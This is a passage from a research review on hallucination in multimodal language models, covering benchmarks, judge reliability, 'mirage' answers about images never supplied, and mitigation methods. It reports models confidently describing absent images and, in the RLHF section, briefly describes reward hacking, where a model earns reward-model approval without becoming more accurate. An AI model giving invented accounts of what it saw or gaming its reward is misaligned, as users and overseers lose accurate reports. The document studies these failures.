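Sun and colleagues tested eleven models and model versions. The table shows five of them, but the averages cover all eleven. Ratings run from 0 to 6, and the last column is for questions that wrongly assume an object is present, such as whether the jam on a plain slice of toast is strawberry.

| Model | Answers with a hallucination | All questions | Environment | Holistic description | Absent object |
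|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-13B | 84% | 1.11 | 1.25 | 1.50 | 0 |
| Kosmos-2 | 68% | 1.69 | 2.67 | 2.50 | 0.25 |
| IDEFICS-80B | 61% | 2.05 | 3.33 | 2.33 | 1.25 |
| InstructBLIP-13B | 58% | 2.14 | 4.08 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| LLaVA-RLHF-13B | 57% | 2.53 | 3.25 | 2.25 | 2.67 |
| Average of all eleven | 65% | 1.94 | 2.87 | 1.77 | 1.31 |

LLaVA-13B did worst partly because Sun and colleagues had chosen questions that were hard for it. They trained LLaVA-RLHF themselves, using people's preferences between answers.

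Of the eight question types, environment questions had the highest average and questions about absent objects had the lowest. A photograph usually contains many clues to its setting, and a single word such as "indoors" can answer an environment question. The low average for holistic descriptions may come as much from their length and invented objects as from misread scenes.

These averages also don't show how often a model hallucinates. Twelve cautious answers rated 3, all free of hallucinations, have the same average as six perfect answers and six hallucinated ones rated 0. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that short or evasive answers can score well and recommend using a second benchmark for helpfulness alongside theirs.

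With only 96 questions, small differences mean little. LLaVA-RLHF-13B hallucinated in 57% of its answers, compared with 55% for the version before preference training, a gap of about two answers. If the questions were a random sample, the margin of error on either figure would be about ten percentage points. Each question type has only 12 questions, so a single answer changes the hallucination rate for that type by more than eight points. That is enough to show that a model fails badly on questions about settings, for example, but not to rank two models that answer them reasonably well.

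### Original and edited pictures

*HallusionBench* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) made grading easier by asking only yes-or-no questions. It has 1,129 questions and 346 images, 181 of them edited by people. The edits include flipping a picture, masking part of it, changing its text or colours, and reversing the order of a series of frames. Many questions have different correct answers for the original and the edited version.

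In the kitchen, the question might be "Is water running from the pipe?" The answer is yes for the original photograph and no for a copy in which an editor has removed the water. A model that always answers yes gets half of these questions right. HallusionBench guards against this with a stricter score, question-pair accuracy, which gives credit for a question only if the model answers it correctly for every version of the image:

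$$\text{qAcc} = \frac{\text{questions answered correctly for every version of the image}}{\text{all questions}}$$

The model that always answers yes scores zero on the kitchen pair. A related score, figure accuracy, gives credit for an image only if every answer about it is correct. This exposes contradictions, such as a model answering yes both when asked if one line is longer than another and when asked if the two are equal.

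Comparing a model's answers for an original picture and an edited version can also suggest why it failed. Guan and colleagues distinguish between language hallucination, where the model answers from prior knowledge, and visual illusion, where it misreads the picture. If a model answers correctly for the original and then gives the same answer, now wrong, for the edited version, they attribute the failure to prior knowledge. GPT-4V, the first version of GPT-4 to read images, failed this way on a map edited to swap Delaware and Arizona, giving the answer that is true of the real United States. If the model answers incorrectly for the original, or becomes uncertain after the edit, they usually call the failure a visual illusion.

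Some questions, including those about maps and charts, don't need an image. The researchers first ask these questions without one and accept an uncertain answer. A confident wrong answer at that stage counts as language hallucination.

The test can misdiagnose a failure. A model whose vision encoder missed the edit would also repeat its first answer, and the failure would be wrongly attributed to prior knowledge. This is unlikely only when the edit is large and obvious.

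GPT-4V did best of the 15 models. According to human graders, it answered 67.6% of individual questions correctly but only 31.4% of question pairs. Claude 3 came second with 21.8% of pairs, as graded by GPT-4. This contradicts the paper's abstract, which puts every model except GPT-4V below 16%. The other 13 models did worse than random guessing, which scored 15.6%. A model can do worse than guessing on pairs if it tends to repeat its answer when the picture changes, because random answers vary.

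GPT-4V answered 38.4% of questions about edited images correctly, about the same as guessing, compared with 79.6% of the easier questions. Guan and colleagues emphasise overreliance on prior knowledge, which fits this pattern, but they attributed more failures to misreading the picture (visual illusion) than to prior knowledge (language hallucination). They classed 46% of GPT-4V's failures as visual illusion, 22% as language hallucination and 32% as mixed or uncertain. For LLaVA-1.5, the shares were 51%, 26% and 23%.

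All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores don't describe current models. The benchmark also tests scene understanding less than its design might suggest. Nearly half of its questions concern charts, tables, maps and text, and many of the others concern optical illusions and geometry. The image sequences come closest to testing scene misrepresentation. They show, for example, something appearing or disappearing, or a car parking or leaving. In the examples that Guan and colleagues examined, GPT-4V could not tell the original order from the reverse. An error like this matters for an agent that has to decide whether a door is opening or closing, or whether its last action worked.

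### How far judge models agree with people

Sun and colleagues compared GPT-4's verdicts with human ones on answers from LLaVA-13B and IDEFICS-80B. GPT-4 agreed with people on whether an answer contained a hallucination in 94% of cases. That is good, but a judge that marked every answer as hallucinated would have agreed with people about 72% of the time, because by the benchmark's own scores about that share of the two models' answers contained a hallucination.

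*Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (2024) reports a later, less favourable check. The researchers reviewed by hand answers that commonly won or lost points in their experiments, and disagreed with about 20% of the scores. The judge had passed some hallucinations and rejected some valid answers. The two figures aren't directly comparable because this sample wasn't random. The researchers blamed the judge's reliance on text and made a version in which GPT-4o also receives the picture. This addresses the problem of the leak missing from the reference answer, but GPT-4o can misread pictures too.

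Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested the benchmarks themselves in *Measuring the Measurers*. They ran each one twice with different random seeds, reworded its questions, and compared its scores with human grading of a sample of answers. They used 20 versions of nine models, with GPT-4o as the judge. The numbers below are correlations, where 1 means the two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly.

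| Benchmark | Same test repeated | Questions reworded | Human grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | 0.9996 | 0.36 | 0.96 |
| MMHal-Bench | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| HQH | 0.998 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

POPE and MMHal-Bench have nearly opposite weaknesses. POPE's scores match human grading closely, but they changed drastically when researchers turned its questions into negative ones. Qwen-VL's accuracy, for example, fell from 79% to 50%. Rewording affects MMHal-Bench less, but its scores vary between runs and match human grading less well. Yan and colleagues attribute the variation to the judge, though the small number of questions probably contributes too.

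HQH, their own benchmark, replaces the 0–6 scale with two more definite tasks. The judge first decides whether the main answer matches the reference, then counts any additional claims that contradict the image. For the kitchen, the judge would mark the good clean as a wrong main answer without having to decide how informative the rest was. The benchmark's designers reported the high correlations themselves, but the results support the idea that judges are better at checking facts than at assigning grades.

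Newer judges agree with people fairly well, at least on definite claims. In *HALP* (2026), GPT-4 matched the consensus of three experts on 97% of 200 examples. For visual hallucinations in medical images, *ClinHallu* (2026) reports 92% agreement between judge and person, and 93% between two people. Agreement can also depend on who does the checking. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) found that three recent judges agreed with one annotator on 90% to 95% of claims, but with another on 80% to 90%. The annotators had labelled different samples, so differences between the claims may partly explain the gap.

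Agreement is probably lower where an answer calls for interpretation. *GroupToM-Bench* (2026) found a correlation of 0.76 between GPT-5's scores and experts' scores on 100 open-ended answers about social situations. Interpreting a social situation resembles working out what has happened in a kitchen, although the benchmark doesn't measure hallucination and a correlation isn't a rate of agreement. None of these figures covers answers about settings or events alone, so judges may grade those answers less well than the figures suggest.

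The model used as the judge also changes over time. The version of GPT-4 that first graded MMHal-Bench is no longer current, and *SHIELD* (2025) used a newer version to regrade even its baseline model. *CHASD* (2026) used GPT-4o, while *ReWEIGH the Evidence* (2026) used GPT-4.1 mini, which still wasn't shown the picture. Two papers' scores can therefore differ because of the judges rather than the models they graded, a problem that comparisons within one paper avoid.

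### Newer tests and the shortage of evidence

There is much less evidence about scene misrepresentation than about object hallucination. MMHal-Bench has 12 questions about settings, while POPE has 9,000 about the presence of objects. Chen and colleagues list another benchmark, PhD, with more than 100,000 questions on topics such as objects, attributes and counting. HQH includes questions about the environment, but its scene class also covers spatial relations, comparisons and text.

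Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 have harder images and better labels, but most still ask about objects or details. *What's in Common?* (Ross, Bordes and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can identify what different scenes have in common, using more than 10,500 examples based on new photographs. Most models could recognise the objects in one image, but even the best had difficulty comparing scenes, and models hallucinated more when the scenes contained similar objects. *FREAK* (2026) uses images edited so that only a detail defies common sense. People checked every item, which kept the benchmark small.

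*LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses 800 images, including 100 in which the whole scene suggests an object that isn't there. Grading these is simple because the correct response is always that the object is absent. They test whether a scene can lead a model to invent an object, but not whether the model has understood the scene.

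Video research has gone further in testing how models describe events. *NOAH*, a benchmark described in *Distorted or Fabricated?* (2026), has over 60,000 samples made from about 9,000 videos, each edited to include a clip that contradicts the surrounding story. It tests whether the model describes that clip or an event that would have fit the story.

For still images, the most careful recent labels come from people who marked the exact words that were wrong. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to detect hallucinations automatically, using 20,000 answers in four languages. Some answers came from five MLLMs, and people wrote 1,600 with deliberate errors. The human-written answers don't go out of date when developers replace a model, and they let researchers include rare kinds of error without relying on a judge model to find them.

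The five classes of error are invention, mischaracterisation, misread text, miscounting and other. Invention includes events, so the good clean would count, but scenes have no class of their own and therefore no separate score. Twenty-seven teams entered, and the best systems' markings overlapped with the human ones by an average of 0.51, where 1 is a perfect match. The human annotators didn't always agree with each other either. In a published example about a protest banner, all of them marked the word "smiley" in the description of a face, but only two thirds marked a claim that the writing contained mathematical symbols. Nobody marked the suggestion that the banner might be critical of the policies under protest, which is a claim about the meaning of the whole scene and may be impossible to check from the picture alone.

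## Models that describe images they were never given

The tests described so far compare a model's answer with a picture. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) instead asked models about images without providing any. When asked for the number on a licence plate, Gemini 3 Pro replied that it was a Texas plate reading BYR 3342. When asked what tissue a microscope slide showed, also without an image, GPT-5 identified kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified heart muscle, and both described the cells.

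Asadi and colleagues use the term "mirage effect" for cases where a model describes visual input it never received, without expressing uncertainty or saying that it is making an assumption. They reserve "hallucination" for invented details about an input that exists. A mirage can be correct, because the model may guess correctly what the missing image shows. The distinction matters little for an agent, which in both cases acts on a claim that nothing in its input supports.

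Phantom-0 is a benchmark for measuring how often models describe images they were never given. It has 200 open-ended questions in 20 categories, including chest X-rays, bird species, circuit diagrams and handwriting, and each question asks about an image that is not provided. An answer counted as a mirage if GPT-5, the judge model, found no admission that the image was missing and no sign of doubt. The models tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, gave such answers more than 60% of the time on average.

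That figure may be slightly too high, because the judge did not check that an answer described an image, so a confident answer from general knowledge would also count. The researchers tried to prevent this by adding "Answer based on the image" to ambiguous questions, such as one about the phase of the moon.

The researchers added a system instruction, a standing message that precedes the user's question, telling models to base their statements on "the visual evidence in the data". This raised the mirage rate of all but one model, and most models reached 90% to 100%. Evaluators often use instructions like this because they improve accuracy when there is an image. In a separate test, putting the words "Number of attachments: 1" before the question also raised the rates sharply.

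### Whether the question is to blame

A user who asks what "this chest X-ray" shows implies that one is attached. Phantom-0 may therefore measure how readily models accept a false premise, and be weak evidence of how they use images.

The paper's tests partly support this objection. Both additions that raised the rate strengthened the suggestion that an image existed. The researchers also told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess. Its accuracy on three benchmarks was lower than when the images were missing but the prompt didn't say so. Asadi and colleagues infer that models guess cautiously when told an image is missing, but otherwise respond as if they had one and exploit more of the patterns in the question. This control shows that wording matters, but because it measured accuracy and not how often GPT-5.1 still described a picture, it doesn't show that honest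 wording would end mirages.

The objection explains some of the behaviour but does not excuse it. An image adds hundreds of tokens to the sequence a model reads, so the input differs when the image is missing. The researchers also found that chat apps detected the missing image more often than the same companies' APIs (the interfaces through which other programs call a model), but the line about an attachment removed that advantage.

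The same model can accept the false premise that it was given an image for some questions and reject it for others, a difference the premise itself can't explain. *OneScene-Bench* (2026), a test of reasoning across several views of a scene, also asked models 1,300 of its questions without images. Gemma-4-31B refused all 300 questions about consistency and 293 of the 300 about spatial reasoning, but only 21 of the 700 about counting. Three other open models refused none.

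Blank images offer another test of the objection. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B all-black images, and it answered 73.9% of the questions as if it could see what they asked about. The model had received an image, as the user's question implied, but the image contradicted its answer. Across ten open models, the rate for black and mismatched images combined ranged from 45% to 88%. The true rates are probably lower, because the judge flagged many answers that human annotators did not consider mirages.

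Results for models newer than those tested in *Mirage* are mixed. *SalArt-VQA* (2026), a test about visible flaws in AI-generated pictures, listed "no image was provided" among the answer options. With the pictures removed, GPT-5.4 chose that option for all 950 questions, while Claude Opus 4.6 chose it only 32.1% of the time and otherwise picked an answer about the missing picture. So the failure isn't inevitable, but it hadn't disappeared from leading models in early 2026. The test covers only one type of question, and GPT-5.4 might do worse on open-ended questions that don't suggest the right response. Ahmed and colleagues also tested the newer GPT-5.5 without images, but 79% of its responses were empty, compared with 38% when it had the images, so the results are weak evidence about mirages.

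### High scores without images

Asadi and colleagues also removed the images from six established benchmarks and tested four models on them. For each model and benchmark, they calculated a mirage score:

$$\text{Mirage score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without images}}{\text{accuracy with images}} \times 100\%$$

On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without the images. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of academic questions with pictures, GPT-5.1 answered 47.9% of the questions correctly without images (829 of 1,730) and 76.0% with them. Its mirage score, which is the first percentage divided by the second, was 63%.

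The score without images overstates how much models can work out from the text, because it includes lucky guesses. MMMU-Pro, a test of visual understanding, has four options per question, so random guessing gets about 25%. GPT-5.1 scored 23 points above that from the text alone and another 28 with the images, so nearly half of its gain over chance came without any visual input.

Models can answer some questions without the image, either from general knowledge or because the wrong options are implausible. Other questions may have appeared in the models' training data. Without images, Gemini 3 Pro did better on two benchmarks when the prompt named the benchmark, which suggests that it had learned patterns specific to those tests.

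To test how well a model could score using such patterns alone, the researchers trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On held-out ReXVQA questions, it outscored every frontier model in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Training on the benchmark's own questions gave it an advantage, so the result is evidence about patterns in ReXVQA. It doesn't show that the other models answered without using the X-rays.

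The researchers propose a correction called B-Clean, which discards every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. This removed 75% of MMMU-Pro, but lucky guesses can account for much of that too. If three models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right on $1 - 0.75^3$, or 58%, of the questions. Ahmed and colleagues applied the same rule to five models and questions from ten benchmarks, including MMMU-Pro. It flagged 61% of the multiple-choice questions, less than the 70% they would expect from guessing alone. It also flagged 17.5% of the open-ended questions, where a lucky guess is much less likely.

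Benchmarks also differ in how much they depend on images. In the same experiment, images raised average accuracy by only about one percentage point on MedXpertQA, a set of expert medical questions. On DocVQA, which asks about scanned documents, images raised it from 12% to 89%. A high score on DocVQA, unlike one on MedXpertQA, is therefore good evidence that a model uses the images.

### Why training allows mirages

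A model given no image can rely only on its language prior. Ahmed and colleagues use a short argument from information theory to explain why ordinary training doesn't correct this.

Training rewards a model for assigning high probability to the correct answer $A$, given a question $Q$ and an image $V$. The lowest average loss it can reach is the entropy $H(A \mid Q, V)$, the uncertainty about the answer that remains when the question and the image are both known. A model that ignores images can do no better than $H(A \mid Q)$. The difference is the information that the image adds to the question:

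$$H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V) = I(A; V \mid Q)$$

Suppose the images in a set of yes-or-no questions always determine the answer, so that $H(A \mid Q, V)$ is zero. If yes and no are equally likely given the wording, ignoring the image adds 1 bit to the loss per question. If the wording makes one answer 90% likely, ignoring the image adds 0.47 bits, and at 99% it adds 0.08. A model therefore gains less in training from using the image when the answers are easier to predict from the wording.

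Training examples nearly always come with the right image, so the training loss does not penalise confident answers when the image is missing or wrong. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that in those cases the model answers as if it had the image that most often accompanies such a question.

This could explain a pattern in *Mirage*, which asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose nonexistent medical images of five kinds, 200 times each. Diagnoses of disease outnumbered normal findings and refusals, and the common ones included heart attack and melanoma. Medical image collections probably contain many such cases, because people photograph moles that worry them. But the prompt stated that one image was attached and asked for a "final diagnosis", which may have made the model more likely to name a disease.

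The formula describes an ideal model, but Ahmed and colleagues also tested the idea on a real one, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. When they trained it further on ordinary examples, each with its correct image, its mirage rate on black and mismatched images rose from 45% to 96%. When they added black and mismatched images to the training data, with declining to answer as the correct response, the rate fell to 6%, but the model also declined 22% of questions that came with the right image. This is fairly strong evidence that the choice of training examples contributes to mirages, at least in this model.

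The prior can also override a picture the model was given. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tested models on pictures of objects with essential parts edited out. Recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, had recognised those parts in more than 90% of the originals. When given the edited pictures along with the result of a simulated perfect detector, the models correctly reported the part as not visible less than 75% of the time in most of these tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 82.2%.

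### Comparing answers with and without the image

If models can answer without an image, they might also ignore an image they are given. A correct answer can't show whether this happened, so *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of it in models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes its input.

They first asked each question with and without its image. If the two answers agreed and used very similar words, they labelled the answer given with the image as mirage-like. If the model said it couldn't answer when the image was missing, they labelled the answer given with the image as non-mirage-like. They left out less clear cases. To keep a question's topic from predicting the label, they had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each question four times, then looked for pairs in which the same image and nearly the same question had produced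 one mirage-like and one non-mirage-like answer.

Next they trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict from the activations whether an answer depended on the image. Guessing would be right half the time. On VQA-RAD, a set of radiology questions, the probes were right 75% of the time for Ovis2.5-2B and 72% for Qwen3-VL-32B. A classifier given only the words of the answers was right 62% and 59% of the time. The activations therefore contain some information about image dependence that the wording of the answers doesn't.

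The evidence is weaker on the other two benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, the probe for Qwen3-VL-32B scored 58% and the word-based classifier 55%. On MedXpertQA, the probe for Ovis2.5-2B scored 68% and the classifier 67%. Another kind of probe, which used the change in activations when the image was added, reached 96% to 97% on VQA-RAD. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the labels also come from comparing the model's responses with and without the image.

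The labels are also uncertain. A model might guess without an X-ray that a patient has pneumonia, then look at the X-ray and correctly confirm it. If it used similar words both times, its second answer would count as mirage-like even though it had used the image. Ben-Levi and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are heuristic and that their findings are correlations.

They suggest that two different processes produce mirages. In one, which they call textual bias, the model answers directly from the wording of the question. In the other, it forms a "spurious image", an internal representation of visual content that isn't there. If they are right, removing clues from the text would help only with the first. Their main evidence is that the probes worked best on VQA-RAD, where nearly every question needs an image. But the probes did no better when they trained separate ones for questions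 that a person could answer without the image and questions that a person couldn't, so the existence of two processes remains a hypothesis.

### Driving questions with black images

In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with questions about road scenes. Their benchmark, DriveBench, has 19,200 images and 20,498 question-answer pairs covering perception (such as whether another vehicle is turning), prediction, planning and the car's own behaviour. They tested 12 models in 17 settings: clean images, 15 kinds of corruption such as fog, motion blur and camera failure, and completely black images.

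For multiple-choice perception questions, accuracy was as follows:

| | Clean images | Black images |
|---|---|---|
| People | 93.3% | – |
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 59.0% | 56.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 17.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 60.0% | 23.5% |

Each question has three options, so random guessing would get about 33%. Four of the seven models did much better than that with black images, and about as well as they did with clean ones. This is partly because the questions specify which camera an object appears in and where, which a model can use to guess how a vehicle is moving. The clean images didn't measurably improve these four models' total scores, but they may have changed individual answers, so the similar totals don't prove that the models ignored the images.

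The large drops in the last three rows may reflect safe behavior, because a model gets no credit for accuracy when it responds that it can't see an image. Qwen2-VL-72B and Phi-3 scored below the guessing rate, as they would if they often declined to choose an answer. The published accuracies don't separate refusals from wrong answers, so we can't tell from them which models responded safely.

Results for the car's own behaviour are less informative. With four options, guessing would get 25%, and GPT-4o scored only 25.5% with clean images, so its score had little room to fall when the images were blacked out. On open-ended questions about prediction and planning, GPT-4o kept about 95% of its score without the images, but GPT-3.5 graded those answers and rewarded sensible general advice, such as keeping a steady speed, which is easy to give without seeing the road.

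Corrupting the images lowered people's scores much more than most models'. People's perception scores, from the same judge, fell from 47.7 with clean images to an average of 38.3 with corrupted ones, while GPT-4o's fell only from 35.4 to 35.3. Together with the black-image results, this suggests that GPT-4o was getting little from the clean images, rather than that it is robust to corruption.

The models could often recognise the corruption but rarely mentioned it unprompted. When Xie and colleagues mentioned the camera failure in the question, GPT-4o's accuracy in that condition fell by 13 points. Models given such a reminder were generally more likely to reply that they couldn't determine the answer. LLaVA-1.5 could usually identify bad weather or motion blur when asked directly, but it kept answering "going ahead" to questions about movement, whatever the corruption.

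"Going ahead" is a reasonable default answer because most traffic does go ahead. In the dataset that DriveBench draws on, it was the right answer to 78.6% of questions about the car's own movement before the researchers rebalanced the sample. A model that always gives this answer will usually be right, but it will be wrong when a vehicle turns across the car's path.

All 12 models date from 2024 or earlier, and none of them was controlling a car. DriveBench shows that a model can give plausible answers about a road it can't see, but not how often this would cause a crash.

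### When a camera or an upload fails

DriveBench's camera-failure setting replaces the pictures from one or more cameras with black frames. If an agent lost its camera images this way, its model could still describe a clear road, and the agent would add that description to its belief state and plan from it. A conventional program that needed the missing data would typically stop with an error and alert someone. The model instead produces a normal-looking sentence, and a planner that receives only the text cannot detect that the image was missing.

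A failed upload may be worse, because software that sends an image to a model can also send a note saying that one is attached. If the image is lost but the note arrives, the model receives much the same input as in the "Number of attachments: 1" test, where mirage rates rose sharply. Agents also usually reach models through APIs, where models detected missing images less often than in chat apps. Asadi and colleagues warn that in medicine, an invented finding could pass from one program to another this way and end up in a report or a clinical decision.

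Software outside the model can catch the simplest failures. *Detect Before You Leap* (2026) proposes treating a missing image as an all-black one, which a pixel check then rejects before the model answers. To find subtler problems, developers can compare a model's answers with and without its images, as Asadi and colleagues recommend for every multimodal evaluation. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) does this for 28 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, and measures separately how often they acknowledge a missing image and how often they answer correctly.

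A pixel check won't detect a frozen camera, because the camera's last frame is an ordinary picture. The model may not detect the problem either. Ahmed and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B real images that didn't belong to the question. The model answered as if they did in 24% of cases when the image was of an unrelated kind and in 38% when it was of the same kind. A picture of the same road from ten seconds earlier would be even harder to recognise as wrong, so the agent's software would need to check when the camera took it.

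## Training and correction methods that reduce hallucination

Researchers have tried to reduce hallucination by changing the examples a model learns from, changing the feedback it gets in training, adjusting its word choices as it writes, or checking its answer afterwards. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) group MLLM safety methods in general similarly in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*. The best-known method of each kind dates from 2023, and its published gains were measured on models far weaker than today's.

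Sun and colleagues suggest that ordinary instruction tuning encourages guessing partly because whoever writes the example answers doesn't know what the model can make out in the picture. If an answer mentions a detail that the vision encoder has lost, the model can match it only by guessing, and training rewards it for doing so.

### Training on questions about absent things

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning*, blamed models' bias toward answering "yes" on one-sided training data. Most early models had trained only on instructions that matched their images, so they had little practice saying that something was absent. The researchers built LRV-Instruction, a set of more than 400,000 instructions with answers, to supply that practice.

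GPT-4 wrote the instructions without seeing the pictures. For each photograph it received a text description, typically captions and coordinates for 21 regions of the image. It wrote ordinary instructions first, with answers of under 30 words, because longer synthetic answers often mention things that the picture doesn't show. Then it wrote misleading ones of three kinds:

- Something absent, such as "What colour is the mop?" for the leaking kitchen.
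- A real object with a wrong attribute, such as "Describe the red bucket" when the bucket is blue.
- False knowledge, such as a changed name or date in a question about a news photograph or chart.

The right response to each is to point out the error. Ten annotators checked a sample of 500 and accepted 85% of the answers, so the model may have learned something wrong from roughly one answer in seven.

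The researchers then trained two models on the data and tested them on MME, a set of yes-or-no questions about perception and reasoning. On questions whose answer is no, mPLUG-Owl's accuracy rose from 55% to 78% and MiniGPT-4's from 54% to 68%. Their accuracy also rose on questions whose answer is yes, by seven and five points respectively, so they hadn't simply learned to answer no to everything.

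The training was less effective against co-occurrence bias. On POPE, the retrained mPLUG-Owl answered 86% of the random questions correctly but only 65% of the adversarial ones, where the absent objects are ones that usually appear alongside those in the picture.

The mix of training examples matters a great deal. In a separate experiment, a model trained only on ordinary instructions got almost none of the misleading ones right, and a model trained only on misleading instructions got 10% of the ordinary ones right. A model trained on equal numbers of each got 92% of the ordinary ones and more than 80% of the misleading ones right.

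*Prescribing the Right Remedy* (2024) also credits the negative examples for the method's success and proposes more targeted training data. Researchers still use negative examples, and Ahmed and colleagues applied them to whole pictures instead of single objects by training a model on black and mismatched images (see the previous section). Like the earlier method, this training made the model decline some questions that came with the right image.

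### Feedback that includes facts about the image

Negative examples show a model what to say, but they don't penalise the false things it says on its own. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does. Sun and colleagues adapted it to images in three stages:

1. They tuned LLaVA on conversations about pictures, adding 122,000 examples based on human annotations.
2. They paid people about $3,000 to compare 10,000 pairs of answers. The instructions were to choose the answer with fewer hallucinations and, if neither had any, the more helpful one. A second model, the reward model, learned to predict these choices.
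3. They had the first model answer more questions and adjusted it to earn higher scores from the reward model, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

The reward model gives each answer a score $r$. Its training loss for a pair is

$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

where $\sigma$ turns the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. If the preferred answer scores one point higher, the loss is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the two scores the other way.

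The reward model can also hallucinate because it starts as a copy of a model that does. If it mistakes the wet kitchen floor for a clean one, it will reward the answer about a good clean. The model in training can then earn high scores without becoming more accurate, which researchers call reward hacking.

Sun and colleagues' method, factually augmented RLHF, gives the reward model human-written text about the image, usually five captions. If one caption reads "Water from a leaking pipe covers the floor," the reward model can detect the error in an answer that says the floor is wet from cleaning. The method also penalises long answers, which tend to contain more hallucinations, and wrong choices on questions with a known answer.

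These are the results for the version with 7 billion parameters:

| Training | LLaVA-Bench (general quality) | MMHal-Bench (0–6) | POPE (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning only | 86.3 | 1.8 | 82.7 |
| With ordinary RLHF | 93.4 | 1.8 | 82.7 |
| With factually augmented RLHF | 94.1 | 2.1 | 81.5 |

Ordinary RLHF made the answers more appealing but did not reduce hallucination. Sun and colleagues found that the model had learned to write longer answers. The added facts raised the MMHal-Bench rating but slightly lowered the POPE score.

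The augmented training raised the rating without reducing the share of answers that contained a hallucination, which Lee and colleagues list as 67% before the training and 68% after it. The rating can rise anyway because it also depends on how informative the answers are. In one published example, the model was asked the gender of the person riding a parked motorcycle that had nobody on it. Earlier versions had guessed a man or a woman. The trained model replied at length that the picture didn't give enough information to tell, which is an improvement, but it still wrote as if there were a rider.

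Lee and colleagues also mention an approach that trains directly on people's preferences without a reward model. This removes errors from the reward model, but errors in the preferences remain.

### Subtracting the guess from a blurred picture

Both of these methods require retraining. In *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proposed a method that changes only how a trained model chooses its next word. The model processes the picture twice, once unaltered and once with random noise added. The noise obscures visual detail, so the model relies more on its language prior. Words that become more likely with the noisy copy are therefore suspect, and the method lowers their scores.

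Before a model chooses a token, it computes a score for every candidate, called a logit. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities. Visual contrastive decoding combines the two sets of scores first:

$$p_{\text{vcd}}(y \mid v, v', q) = \text{softmax}\big[(1+\alpha)\,\text{logit}(y \mid v, q) - \alpha\,\text{logit}(y \mid v', q)\big]$$

Here $v$ is the picture, $v'$ is the noisy copy and $q$ is the question. The formula leaves out the tokens already written. $\alpha$ sets the strength of the subtraction. The model behaves normally when $\alpha$ is 0, and Leng and colleagues set it to 1.

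One of their pictures shows a black banana among other fruit. As they added noise, the model moved towards calling it yellow or green, because bananas usually are. The scores below are invented to show the arithmetic for two candidate words:

| | Yellow | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Score with the picture | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Probability with the picture | 55% | 45% |
| Score with the noisy copy | 2.5 | 0.5 |
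| Combined score | 2 × 2.0 − 2.5 = 1.5 | 2 × 1.8 − 0.5 = 3.1 |
| Final probability | 17% | 83% |

"Yellow" was slightly ahead, but most of its support remained when the picture was unreadable. "Black" depended on the picture, so it wins.

The model's predictions from the noisy copy also reflect useful knowledge, such as grammar, and subtracting them could promote nonsense. A second rule guards against this by excluding any word whose probability, given the clean picture, is less than a tenth of the most likely word's. "Black" passes easily in this example. If the model had given "yellow" a probability of 95% and "black" 5%, the rule would have excluded "black". The method therefore can't correct an error when the model gives the wrong word a probability more than ten times that of the right one.

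Leng and colleagues tested three models on POPE questions from three image collections, and accuracy rose in every combination. The largest gain in F1 was 7.4 points. But F1 can improve without any reduction in hallucination, as the earlier discussion of POPE explained. The table therefore separates present from absent objects, using the published precision and recall for the adversarial COCO questions:

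| Model | Present objects recognised | Absent objects accepted |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 72.8% → 83.3% | 14.8% → 21.5% |
| Qwen-VL | 72.6% → 82.1% | 8.1% → 13.5% |
| InstructBLIP | 79.0% → 79.4% | 27.3% → 20.3% |

The method reduced hallucination only in InstructBLIP. LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL identified more absent objects as present with the method than without it, but their accuracy rose because they missed far fewer objects that were present.

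### A challenge to contrastive decoding

*The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) offers an explanation for this pattern. Adding noise to the image made LLaVA-1.5 answer "no" more often on POPE rather than invent objects, presumably because it could no longer find the object. The model answered "yes" to 39% of the random COCO questions with the clean image, but to only 28% with the noisy copy. Subtracting the tendency to answer "no" that the noisy copy produces therefore pushes the model towards "yes".

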